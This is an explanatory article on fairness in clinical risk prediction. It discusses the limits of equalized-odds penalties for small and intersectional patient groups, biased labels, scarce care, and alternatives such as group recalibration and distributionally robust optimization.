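No known published account describes a model trained with an equalized-odds penalty or constraint guiding routine care. Reviews of the field give little reason to expect one. None of the methods that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed had been tested in real clinical use. *A Survey on Optimization and Machine Learning-Based Fair Decision Making in Healthcare* (Chen and Marrero, 2024) covers 103 papers and classifies them by type of bias, fairness metric and mitigation technique. However, hospitals and software companies don't have to publish how they train their models, so a model trained this way could be in use without any public record of its effects.

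## How well does the penalty work for small and overlapping groups?

Several results in the previous sections depended on very few patients, such as the 11 Native American patients in the antibiotic study. Small groups make it harder to apply the penalty and to check its results, because both require enough patients in each group who had the outcome. Combining attributes, such as race and sex, makes the groups even smaller.

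### How researchers draw the groups

Someone has to choose the groups before training starts. In their 2020 comparison, Pfohl and colleagues put every patient with a recorded Hispanic ethnicity into a "Hispanic" group and everyone else into a group for their recorded race, so a Black Hispanic patient counted only as Hispanic. The researchers then merged groups with few outcomes into "Other". At Stanford, this moved American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander patients into "Other" and left five groups. In the Boston intensive-care data, it left only two, "White" with 18,531 patients and "Other" with 7,639.

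A model can satisfy equalized odds between white and "Other" patients and still miss many deaths among the Black patients grouped under "Other." Suppose it flags 80% of the white patients who die. Among 100 "Other" patients who die, it flags 32 of the 50 who are Black (64%) and 48 of the 50 who are not (96%). The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so the penalty does not correct the lower rate for Black patients.

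A broad category can hide the same problem even when no groups have been merged. The Pooled Cohort Equations tend to underestimate risk in people of South Asian origin and overestimate it in Chinese patients, so they could look more accurate for a single "Asian" group than they are for either group.

Some categories mostly reflect how a hospital keeps records. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) used 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. Race was "Other" in 38% of them, a category that included people who declined to answer or could not. A hospital can learn little from an unequal error rate in such a group about whom to help or how.

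Merging small groups is a reasonable response to scarce data, because error rates for a group with three or four outcomes would be mostly noise. But the penalty then doesn't protect each of the smallest groups separately. When Pfohl and colleagues penalized differences between the sexes, they also left out eight Stanford patients whose records listed neither male nor female.

### Choosing the comparison

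The penalties in the 2020 study compare each group's scores with those of all patients. Most patients belong to the largest group, so its gap will usually look small. In this invented example, the scores are averages among patients who had the outcome.

| Group | Share of patients with the outcome | Mean score | Gap from all patients | Gap from all patients outside the group | Largest gap from any one group |
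|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 5% | 0.40 | 0.185 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| C | 5% | 0.50 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A group's gap from all patients equals its gap from everyone outside the group, multiplied by the share of patients outside it. For group A that is 0.15 × 10%, or 0.015. In an audit that used this measure, group A would appear to have almost no problem and group B a large one, although each is 0.15 from the other. Pfohl and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, in which 54% of the Stanford patients were white and 4% were Black.

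One alternative is to compare each group with everyone outside it. This removes the discount for A, but B and C are still compared with a group made up mostly of A. Another is to compare every pair of groups, which treats A and B alike and also captures the gap of 0.10 between B and C. However, five groups make 10 pairs and 30 groups make 435, and a comparison between two small groups contains the sampling error of both. With many small groups, much of the pairwise penalty would come from noise.

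### When a batch contains no cases

Pfohl and colleagues trained their model of hospital deaths on batches of 512 patients. About 4% of the Stanford patients were Black, and about 2% of those patients died in hospital. A random batch would contain about 20 Black patients, and the expected number of deaths among them is

512 × 0.04 × 0.02 ≈ 0.4.

About 66% of batches would contain no Black patient who died, 27% would contain one, and 6% would contain two or more. In a batch with none, the penalty can't compare true positive rates for Black patients. In a batch with one, the group's mean score is that patient's score.

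Averaging over thousands of batches evens out the random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that comes from squaring. If a batch has n cases from a group, the squared gap is on average about

(true gap)² + (variance of the scores among the group's cases)/n.

Suppose the scores of patients who died have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the groups match perfectly. With one case from a group in the batch, the penalty averages about 0.04, four times what a real gap of 10 percentage points would add. With 100 cases, this bias would be only 0.0004. Training can reduce the bias only by giving the group's future cases more similar scores. The penalty therefore makes the model distinguish less between patients in a small group, even when there is no disparity to fix.

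Larger batches help, but a developer would need about 12,500 patients per batch to expect ten deaths among Black patients. Drawing extra patients from small groups allows smaller batches, and weights can correct for the oversampling. But neither approach adds new patients. Only about 155 Black patients in the Stanford data died in hospital, and about 125 of them would be in the training set. A model trained repeatedly on the same 125 people may equalize scores for them but not for other patients.

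Checking whether the penalty worked is just as hard. The Stanford test set would contain about 15 Black patients who died. If a model flagged 12 of them, its true positive rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 93%. Pfohl and colleagues averaged their results over ten models, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from having so few test patients, because all ten models were tested on the same patients.

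### Fair by race, fair by sex, unfair to Black women

Larger groups would ease these problems, but they can hide unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example in which a classifier flags only Black men and white women. Suppose the four combinations of race and sex are equally common and have the same outcome rate. The table shows the share of patients flagged, which is the same for patients with and without the outcome.

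| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| White | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a classifier misses every Black woman who has the disease, but its true and false positive rates are both 50% for Black patients, white patients, women and men. It satisfies equalized odds by race and by sex, so a penalty on race plus a penalty on sex would be zero.

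In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tested their model for predicting deaths in intensive care on 4,400 stays, 494 of which ended in death. They divided patients into 30 groups by ethnicity, gender and type of insurance. The model flagged 33 of the 41 Black patients who died (80%). Among Black women who died, it flagged 17 of the 18 with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people (94%), but only two of the five with insurance in the "Other" category (40%).

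The last figure has a 95% interval from 12% to 77%. If this were the only comparison, a difference this large between the two groups of women would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But 30 groups allow 435 comparisons, so a few such differences are unsurprising. Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is imprecise. Their evidence on false positive rates is better, because far more patients survived than died. The overall false positive rate in the "Other" ethnic category was 28%, but it ranged from 21% to 37% across four subgroups of 117 to 207 patients.

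Splitting groups also makes gaps look bigger for arithmetical reasons. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) audits a model that predicts strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. The gap in true positive rates was 1.8 percentage points by race, 3.2 by gender and 9.4 across combinations of the two. The paper takes this as evidence that audits of one attribute at a time underestimate disparities. But the rate for a race is an average of the rates for its men and women, so the highest rate among the combined groups must be at least as high as the highest for any single race or gender, and the lowest must be at least as low. Splitting groups further therefore never shrinks the largest gap, and sampling error alone will usually widen it.

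In a more useful check, Souligne and Subbian estimated the gaps that would appear if group membership were random. These were about as large as the real gaps. Souligne and Subbian suggest that the real gaps come from other differences between patients, such as their illnesses, but chance could explain them too.

### How many patients does an audit need?

La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2026), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, calculated how often a large hospital would have enough data to detect differences in outcome rates between groups. They grouped 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019 by sex, race, age and preferred language, which gave 270 four-way groups. To detect a difference between an outcome rate of 20% in one group and 50% in another, they needed at least 175 patients per group. Every group defined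 by a single attribute was large enough, but only about 65% of the four-way groups were. For a difference between 40% and 50%, only 20% of the four-way groups were large enough.

Their requirement is stricter than a textbook calculation, which gives about 40 patients per group for a single comparison of 20% with 50%. The higher figure presumably allows for many comparisons at once.

Even so, the calculation understates the difficulty for equalized odds, because it concerns how common an outcome is rather than how often a model errs. Only patients with the outcome count towards a true positive rate. Distinguishing a rate of 80% from one of 50% takes as many observations as distinguishing 20% from 50%, so by the same standard an audit would need 175 patients with the outcome in each group. If one patient in ten has the outcome, each group would need 1,750 patients, but the average four-way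 group had about 740.

About 95 groups were too small for the easier comparison. Each had fewer than 175 patients, so together they contained at most about 8% of the admissions. An audit could therefore cover nearly everyone and still leave out the rarest combinations, which an intersectional audit most needs to reach. Smaller hospitals would have to leave out many more combinations.

The usual bootstrap method estimates how much a result could vary by drawing repeated samples from the same patients. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes this method as unreliable for very small groups and proposes tests that adapt to group size. If a model flags all five cases in a group, every new sample drawn from those five patients also gives a detection rate of 100%, so the estimated uncertainty is zero.

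Another remedy is a prior, which works like adding a few imaginary patients to each group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that used one for small subgroups. If two of a group's five cases were flagged, adding ten imaginary cases at an overall rate of 80% would raise the group's rate from 40% to 67% (ten of 15). This prevents false alarms about gaps between groups, but it would also hide much of a real gap in a small group.

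### Penalizing combined groups

The simplest intersectional penalty uses the ordinary formula and treats each combination of attributes as its own group, as Pfohl and colleagues did with race and sex in their 2022 statin study. In the example of 512 patients, splitting Black patients by sex would leave each half with about 0.2 expected deaths per batch, and 82% of batches would contain no deaths from that half.

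Kearns and colleagues extended the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues to cases with too many groups to list. An auditor algorithm searches for the combination of attributes with the largest violation, and a learner algorithm retrains the classifier with a penalty for that violation. The two alternate for thousands of rounds.

The search has to be limited to groups that the protected attributes define simply. No imperfect classifier could be fair to every possible group, because one possible group is exactly the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues also proved that finding the group treated least fairly is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often find it in practice.

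They measure the violation for false positives as

(share of all patients who are in the group and don't have the outcome) × (gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate)

and require it to stay below a limit γ. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up 50% of the total may differ from the overall rate by 2 percentage points, a group that makes up 4% may differ by 25 points, and a group that makes up 1% may differ by any amount. The weighting is necessary because nobody can measure a tiny group's rate precisely, but it means that protection fades as groups get smaller.

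Kearns and colleagues tested the method on 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high crime rates. The classifier was wrong for 12% of communities when they allowed a violation of 0.025, and for 21% when they allowed none. A rule that always predicted low crime would have been wrong for 30%. They measured these results on the training data, so the results don't show whether the fairness would carry over to new data. The method also produces a random mixture of classifiers, which is as awkward to use in a clinic as the mixtures described earlier.

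The best clinical comparison comes from Lett and colleagues, who predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. They used data from Boston Children's Hospital and 160,016 visits to another Boston hospital. Their algorithm balanced overall accuracy against the highest false negative rate in any group, rather than using an equalized-odds penalty. They chose this goal because a developer can achieve equal error rates by making the model worse for the groups it serves well.

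| Model, 160,016 visits | Mean false negative rate across combined groups |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 14.2% |
| Adjusted for race or ethnicity and for gender separately | 13.2% |
| Adjusted for their combinations | 12.5% |

Adjusting for combinations reduced missed admissions by a further 0.7 percentage points, or about seven in every 1,000 admitted patients. The overall AUROC stayed at 0.85. In the children's data, the AUROC was also nearly unchanged, but average precision fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

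The benefit for the smallest groups is much less certain. Lett and colleagues report that the false negative rate for non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys fell from 13.4% with separate adjustment to 10.3% with combined adjustment (p = 0.02). But the hospital had admitted only 11 American Indian or Alaska Native children of either sex, and the intervals for both rates run from zero to about 30%. The p-value comes from 100 random splits of the same records into training and test halves. It is evidence that the improvement was fairly consistent across splits, which is weaker than evidence of improvement in new patients. Lett and colleagues excluded groups that made up less than 0.1% of patients, so the method could not adjust for them specifically.

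Cava Lab's *Understanding unwarranted variations in emergency care* (2023) goes further and suggests that machine learning may be the wrong tool for some uses if the data can't adequately represent marginalized groups.

### Letting the data choose the groups

Unfair treatment may also affect groups that no standard category describes. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) presents the "unfairness tree", which searches for such groups. At each step, it tests whether the model's performance varies with each patient characteristic, such as age or blood pressure. It splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of variation, then repeats the test within each part until it finds no further variation.

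In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree split a fair model 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It detected large calibration errors 94% of the time. It was weaker when the model gave wrong scores only to patients with the outcome or only to those without it, the kind of fault equalized odds concerns. Identifying a combination of two characteristics was also harder than identifying one.

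Neher and Wolfson then applied the tree to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using trial data on 30,510 patients. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure repeatedly defined groups in which the models performed differently. One model underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited a long time for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease, a group that an audit by race and sex would not have examined separately.

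The method is better at finding overlooked groups than at protecting known small ones. Neher and Wolfson recommend ignoring groups of fewer than about 50 patients, because estimates for groups that small often don't hold up in new data. They also call the estimated gaps exploratory, since the tree is built to select large gaps and some of those will be inflated by chance. A developer could use the results to decide which groups to study next, but adding those groups directly to a penalty would risk training the model to correct noise.

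### Are race and sex the same kind of category?

The penalty uses the same formula whether the groups are races, sexes or age bands. Pfohl and colleagues criticize this, arguing that racial categories are a social classification with a history in racism, and that treating them as uniform populations reinforces the idea that race accurately describes human biology. They think researchers should attribute differences between races mainly to structural racism, whereas differences between the sexes may also come from physiology. Lett and colleagues likewise treat race, ethnicity and gender as imperfect proxies for racism, sexism and barriers to care.

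The objection is strongest against models that use race as an input, such as the Pooled Cohort Equations and the first version of UTICalc, because these models can present the effects of living conditions or medical care as a fixed trait. It is weaker against audits, because an auditor can check whether a model misses more illness in Black patients without believing that race is biological. The audit makes sense because hospitals and society treat people differently according to race, and nobody could measure the result of that treatment without racial categories.

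Treating race and sex alike can still mislead a developer. In the Swedish screening programme, the separate cut-off for women had some biological basis because of where their cancers occur. A gap in missed cancers between racial groups should first prompt questions about access to care, and a hospital might do more good by improving access than by changing a threshold.

The cause of a difference doesn't settle whether a risk estimate should reflect it. If poverty and discrimination have given a patient a higher risk of heart disease, the higher risk is real, and a penalty that lowers the patient's score could keep them from getting a useful drug. If doctors have failed to diagnose the disease in that patient's group, the records understate the risk. Either can happen with race or sex. A developer therefore has to find out why the records differ, which the penalty can't do.

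## When is there still a case for equal error rates?

The argument for a calibrated score and a single threshold is weaker when records miss more disease in one group than in another, when treatment is scarce, or when one group benefits more from treatment. Equal error rates are then easier to defend, especially when treatment is scarce, although they seldom correct these problems exactly.

### When doctors miss the disease

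A model learns from recorded diagnoses, so patients with undiagnosed disease count as healthy. Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and that doctors diagnose all 100 in group A but only 60 in group B.

If the records of the 40 undiagnosed patients otherwise look like those of the 60 diagnosed ones, comparing true positive rates can reveal an error that a calibration check misses. A model that can identify group B's patients will underestimate their risk by 40%, so a patient with a real risk of 15% will score 9% and fall below a 10% threshold. A calibration check would not detect this because the scores match the recorded diagnoses. The true positive rate would still be accurate because the model flags the same share of the 60 recorded cases as of all 100. If the groups are otherwise alike, B's rate would be lower than A's. Lowering B's threshold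 to 6% would equalize the two rates, so that B's patients are again treated according to their real risk.

This is probably the best argument for equal opportunity in medicine. It doesn't extend to equalized odds, because undiagnosed patients whom the model flags count as false positives. The argument also depends on knowing that doctors missed cases. If group B really had only 60 cases and doctors diagnosed them all, the records could look the same, and lowering the threshold would lead doctors to treat people with little to gain.

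The advantage disappears when doctors miss unusual cases, which is more likely than missing cases at random. Suppose the 40 undiagnosed patients had unusual symptoms, and the model, trained on typical cases, flags only 10 of them.

| | Group A | Group B, by the records | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 48 | 58 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 58% |
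| Patients without the disease | 900 | 940 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 94 | 84 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Share ill among the unflagged | 2.4% | 1.4% | 4.9% |

This model meets equalized odds exactly when judged against the records, but it misses 42% of the actual cases in group B and 20% in group A. A model calibrated to the records would also be wrong, because it would give the unflagged patients in group B an average risk of 1.4% when their real risk is 4.9%.

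### When the label stands for something else

Sometimes the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the model mentioned earlier, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The model used health care costs as a stand-in for need.

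Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme. At that score, according to a summary by the American research foundation NIHCM, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

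Equal error rates would not have helped, because a very ill patient whose care had cost little would count as a true negative, so passing them over would not be an error. Calibration to cost would have had the same flaw. The researchers found the problem by comparing the actual illnesses of patients who had the same score, which is a calibration check against a better label. The remedy was also a better label. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the researchers and the manufacturer combined predicted cost with predicted chronic illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

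A label can also be wrong for a group that an audit by race or sex would not examine. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva et al., 2025) describes a model that warns intensive-care staff of circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead. The hospital's records did not include who had circulatory failure, so the developers inferred it from high blood lactate and a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. But neurological patients often receive drugs that keep their blood pressure up, so the label may be wrong for them.

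Some labels are based on assumptions about the population in which doctors developed them. The usual scale for grading knee arthritis from X-rays was developed in the 1960s in a white British population. Grote and Keeling discuss a study by Pierson and colleagues, who trained a model to predict the pain that patients reported. The model accounted for much more of the extra pain among Black patients than the scale did. Surgeons rely on the grade when they decide whether to operate, so a better measure could make more Black patients eligible for surgery.

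### When patients are missing from the data

Outcomes are often known only for people whom somebody chose to test. Similarly, a lender knows who repays only among the applicants it approved. Suppose it approved a wide range of applicants from group A but only the strongest from group B. B's good applicants then look easy to recognize, and a threshold that equalizes true positive rates among past borrowers will be too strict for the rest of B. Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that, under conditions like these, the adjusted model disadvantages the same group the lender had treated harshly.

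The same could happen in a hospital that tested one group's patients only when their symptoms were obvious. The model would seem to catch most of that group's cases because the data would contain few cases that are hard to detect.

Kallus and Zhou illustrated the effect with New York's stop-and-frisk records, which cover only people the police stopped. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that it targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in the records. When they weighted the records to match the city's population, the estimated share of innocent people targeted stayed at 11% for white residents but rose to 14% for Black residents and 20% for white Hispanic residents. A version that met equalized odds in the records still had a gap, though a smaller one, with 15% for white residents and 22% for white Hispanic residents.

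The city example is weaker than the proof because its figures depend on a doubtful assumption. The weights correct for race and police precinct, but not for the officers' reasons for suspicion. Kallus and Zhou assumed those reasons would be as common among other residents as among people the police had stopped.

Hospitals are better placed to make this correction, because they usually have records of the patients they didn't test. They can give more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones, much as researchers reweight for patients lost to follow-up. The method works only if doctors decided whom to test using information in the records.

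### When places are limited

Since December 2024, UCLA's health system has used predicted cost to choose patients on one kind of Medicare plan for a care management programme. Cost is a more natural label here than in the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the programme aims to reduce the use of care. According to the trial listing on TrialX, each month staff identify the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs, contact a random 250 of them, and put the others on a waiting list for ten months.

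In a programme like this, the threshold depends on the number of places as well as on the harms and benefits of treatment. The number of sick people reached in each group is the group's true positive rate multiplied by the number of sick people in it. With a fixed number of places, giving one to a patient means withholding it from someone else.

In the invented model of 200 patients, group A has 30 patients at each of the two higher risks, 40% and 20%, and group B has 10 at each. Suppose a prevention programme has 60 places. Filling them in order of risk means taking all 40 patients with a 40% risk and drawing lots for the other 20 places among the 40 patients with a 20% risk. The table compares this rule with the best rules that equalize error rates. The fractions are averages over many draws.

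| Rule for 60 places | Future patients reached in A (of 20) | Future patients reached in B (of 10) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 15 (75%) | 5 (50%) | 20 |
| Equal opportunity | 12.7 (63%) | 6.3 (63%) | 19 |
| Equalized odds | 12.4 (62%) | 6.2 (62%) | 18.6 |

Equal opportunity reaches one fewer person in total, but it reaches more people in group B. When there was no limit on places, raising group A's threshold took the drug from patients in A and gave nothing to B. Here every place taken from A goes to someone in B, so a hospital could reasonably accept the loss in order to reach the same share of future patients in each group.

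Under equal opportunity, about seven people in group B with a 5% risk would get a place while about 27 people in group A with a 20% risk would not. If the scores are right, this is hard to defend to the 27. It would be easier to defend if the hospital had reason to think the records understate risk in group B.

Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia, in *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, studied equalized odds with a fixed number of places, and their method gives the last row of the table. They showed that a rule satisfying equalized odds always exists if lotteries are allowed. They then tested whether such rules could meet three conditions that economists expect of a fair division:

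- Adding places should never reduce anyone's chance of getting one.
- If some people leave and take their share of the places with them, everyone else's chances should stay the same.
- If someone leaves without a place, nobody else's chance should fall.

Filling places in order of risk meets all three conditions. Equalized odds can meet the condition on added places without reaching fewer people. But the only rule that meets both equalized odds and the condition on people who leave with their share gives everyone the same chance, whatever their risk. The loss can be nearly as large with the condition on people who leave without a place. Any rule that meets both that condition and equalized odds can, in some cases, reach only a tiny fraction of the people whom equalized odds alone would reach.

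When someone leaves the list, their group's error rates change, and the rule must then move places between people to make the rates match again. On a list of thousands, one departure would probably change very little. On a transplant list with a few dozen patients, a doctor might have to explain why someone's chance fell when a competitor dropped out.

### The argument from Rawls

In *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues defend equal error rates when care is scarce, using two principles from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Fair equality of opportunity requires that people have equal chances to succeed whatever their background. The difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

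Calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity generally can't all hold, so a hospital must choose between them. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues argue for equalized odds, which they see as giving people with similar medical need a similar chance of priority. They reject demographic parity because it ignores how ill people are, and so fails the sickest patients when one group has more disease. They reject calibration because scarce care depends on how patients are ranked, and they think a perfectly calibrated model can still rank patients wrongly.

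The case against calibration is overstated. If 20% of patients with a score of 20% fall ill and 5% of those with a score of 5% do, the first group is at higher risk. A calibrated model can fail to distinguish patients with different risks, but it can't systematically rank low-risk patients above high-risk ones.

One way to measure fairness in ranking is to take pairs of patients from different groups and check how often the model gave the higher risk to the one who had the event first. Researchers applied this measure to predictions of ten-year stroke risk among Black and white participants in three American cohort studies. In pairs of one Black and one white patient, a standard survival model ranked the two correctly 83% of the time when the Black patient had the stroke first, but only 62% of the time when the white patient did. The model ranked 72% of pairs correctly among Black patients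 and 75% among white patients, so checking each group separately would have missed this gap.

A calibrated model would produce this pattern if Black participants had more strokes and therefore higher scores. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues show that raising one group's scores makes the model better at ranking that group's patients first when they should come first, but worse at doing the same for the other group. Closing the stroke gap would mean moving Black patients down the list relative to white patients. If Black patients are the less advantaged group in American health care, the difference principle is a reason to leave the gap alone, even though equalized odds is a reason to close it.

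PREVENT, the risk calculator in the current American guidelines, ranks men and women against each other less accurately when the woman has a cardiovascular event first, so closing this gap would help women. In records of about 20,000 patients, it correctly gave the man the higher risk in 82% of the man-woman pairs where he had an event first, and correctly gave the woman the higher risk in 76% of the pairs where she did.

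The main dispute is over what "need" means. Under equalized odds, the people in need are those who go on to have a stroke, but when doctors decide on treatment, they know only each patient's risk. Someone who thinks fairness concerns what doctors could have known will want patients with equal risk to be treated equally.

Another difficulty is that equalized odds compares groups, while the claim to a fair chance belongs to individuals. The philosopher Sune Holm had defended equal error rates as an application of John Broome's principle of fairness. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that the principle requires equal chances for actual individuals, which equal rates across groups don't provide. In the programme with 60 places, equal opportunity gives future patients in each group a 63% chance of a place on average. But in group B, a future patient with a score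 of 40% is certain to get a place, while one with a score of 5% has a chance of about 8%.

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues limit their argument to cases where patients compete for care. They write that when a hospital can offer a cheap preventive service to everyone eligible, calibration, error rates at the threshold or clinical usefulness in each group may matter more than the ranking between groups. Statins fit that description well, so the argument gives little support to the equalized-odds penalty in the Stanford studies.

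### When one group benefits more

The best threshold depends on the harm and benefit of treatment, so if either differs between groups, the best threshold does too, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

If statins are worthwhile from a 7.5% risk for the average patient in the Stanford study, the same formula puts the threshold at about 11% for people with an LDL of 2.0 mmol/L and about 5% for people with an LDL of 4.5 mmol/L. Racial groups are unlikely to differ that much in average LDL, so any difference between their best thresholds would be smaller.

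A missed case can also harm some people more than others. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, give the example of a lender or employer turning down a qualified applicant, which harms the applicant more if they have few alternatives. In medicine, a patient who can easily return to the doctor loses less from a missed diagnosis than one who can't. If the benefit of finding the disease is nine times the harm of needless treatment, the best risk threshold is 10%. If the benefit is 18 times the harm for patients who are unlikely to come back, their threshold should be about 5%.

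Gupta and colleagues conclude that equal true positive rates don't guarantee equal benefit, and that a fair policy should compare patients' outcomes rather than how often the model is right. This supports different thresholds for different groups, but not necessarily the ones that equalize error rates. A group that gains more from treatment should have a lower threshold, which could widen the gap in true positive rates if that group already has the higher rate. When the relevant facts, such as LDL, are in a patient's record, a doctor can use them directly instead of relying on a group average.

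### Making results worse to make them equal

A developer can equalize error rates by making a model worse for the group it serves better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* and give cancer screening as one example. Raising group A's threshold to 30% in the invented model also levels down, because six more future patients in group A go without the drug and nobody in group B gains.

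Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to measuring fairness only by the size of the gap between groups. They think a gap is a useful warning that a model may be failing a group, but a poor target for training, and would rather require a minimum level of performance for every group. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that whether a parity metric is suitable depends on what the predicted outcomes are worth to the people concerned. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* raises the possibility that neither parity nor calibration is the right criterion for fairness, and defends some departures from calibration where base rates differ.

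Defenders of equal error rates can reply that equal opportunity does not require levelling down. The Swedish screening programme lowered the cut-off for women instead of raising it for men, and accepted that this would mean more colonoscopies. Equalized odds leaves less room for such a choice, because it limits the model's performance in every group to what it achieves in the group it predicts worst.

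The objection is also weaker when places are limited, because what one group loses another can gain. In the example with 60 places, group A loses 2.3 future patients and group B gains 1.3. The remaining objection is that the exchange is inefficient, and a hospital might accept some inefficiency to help the group it has served badly.

A philosophical reply is that unequal error rates can be wrong because an injustice caused them, such as years of poor care, and not because equality is good in itself. On this view, a gap can be unjust even though making the better-served group worse off would improve nothing. This is a reason to object to the gap, but not a reason to use a training penalty, which rewards any change that narrows the gap, including one that only makes the better-served group worse off.

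Helping the worst-off group may also sacrifice less utility than full equality. Using German credit data, Gupta and colleagues found that separate thresholds chosen to do the most for the worse-off group kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility, while removing the difference in welfare between the groups kept less than 75%. These figures depend on the values the researchers assigned to each outcome, and a hospital would have to choose its own.

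Hoche and colleagues leave the choice between these aims to developers. They advise correcting a gap only if it is statistically significant, large enough to matter and likely to affect many patients. If a hospital will see very few patients from the badly served group, they think a correction that makes the model worse overall could do more harm than good, and that the hospital should record the weakness and restrict the model's use. This is sensible for a single hospital, but if every hospital followed it, a rare group might never get a model that worked for it. (Their framework also defines equalized odds as equal AUROC, which is a much weaker requirement than equal error rates.)

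Equalizing a model's error rates could preserve an inequality elsewhere in care. Grote and Keeling suppose that the knee-pain model is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones, which they acknowledge is speculative. That difference would violate equalized odds. But if doctors using the old scale have underestimated Black patients' pain, the model's greater accuracy for them could make the final diagnoses more equal. Making the model less accurate for Black patients would satisfy the criterion but leave more of their pain untreated.

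## Which other methods help groups that a model serves badly?

A hospital that rejects the equalized-odds penalty may still have a model that misjudges risk in one group of patients. It could correct the scores for that group, train the model on different data or inputs, or train it towards a different goal. In comparisons on patient records, more elaborate methods have seldom done better than training one model on everyone, checking its calibration in each group and correcting the scores where they are off.

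### Correcting the scores group by group

Group recalibration leaves the trained model alone. For each group, a developer compares the model's scores with what happened to the patients and fits a curve that converts scores into observed risks. The usual curve has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

log-odds of the corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of the score

The log-odds of a risk r is ln(r/(1 − r)). Changing a moves all the scores up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them closer together. Suppose the fit for one group gives a = 1.10 and b = 1.5. A score of 10% then stays at 10%, but 5% becomes 3.5% and 20% becomes 27%. This group's original scores were too close together, much like those of the penalized statin models.

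The curve keeps patients within a group in the same order, so it can't help if the model doesn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients. It is also fitted to the records, so if doctors have missed disease in a group, it will lower that group's scores to match them.

Recalibration needs far less data than a new model because it estimates only two numbers per group, but the calibration curve is unreliable where there are few patients, as it was for Black men at the 20% threshold in the cohort study of statins. Recalibration also requires the patient's group each time the model runs, so recalibrating by race amounts to using race as an input at the last step.

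### A separate model for each group

Training a separate model for each group lets predictors such as age or blood pressure matter more in one group than in another, but each model then learns only from its own group's patients.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested separate models for each racial and ethnic group in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, using data from 4,230 Californian patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, which could guide how closely doctors follow each patient. Compared with a single model that ignored race, separate models lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.74 for Black patients and from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic patients and Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. For White patients, the largest group, it fell by only 0.01. The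 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients had only about 61 recurrences within three years, which is very little data for training a separate model.

Training a separate model for each group on far more data removes most of the loss in performance but doesn't produce a clear gain. In the 5.8 million insurance records of the statin study, Pfohl and colleagues found that separate models came close to the AUROC of a single model in some groups, mainly the large ones. Separate models often improved calibration for some groups, but recalibrating the single model could have done the same.

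### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a group that makes up 4% of patients gets only 4% of the weight. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) still trains a single model, but tries to minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Unlike a penalty on gaps between groups, this objective doesn't improve when predictions get worse for the group that the model serves best.

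The usual algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats two steps. First, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's current loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Then it adjusts the model to lower the weighted sum of the groups' losses.

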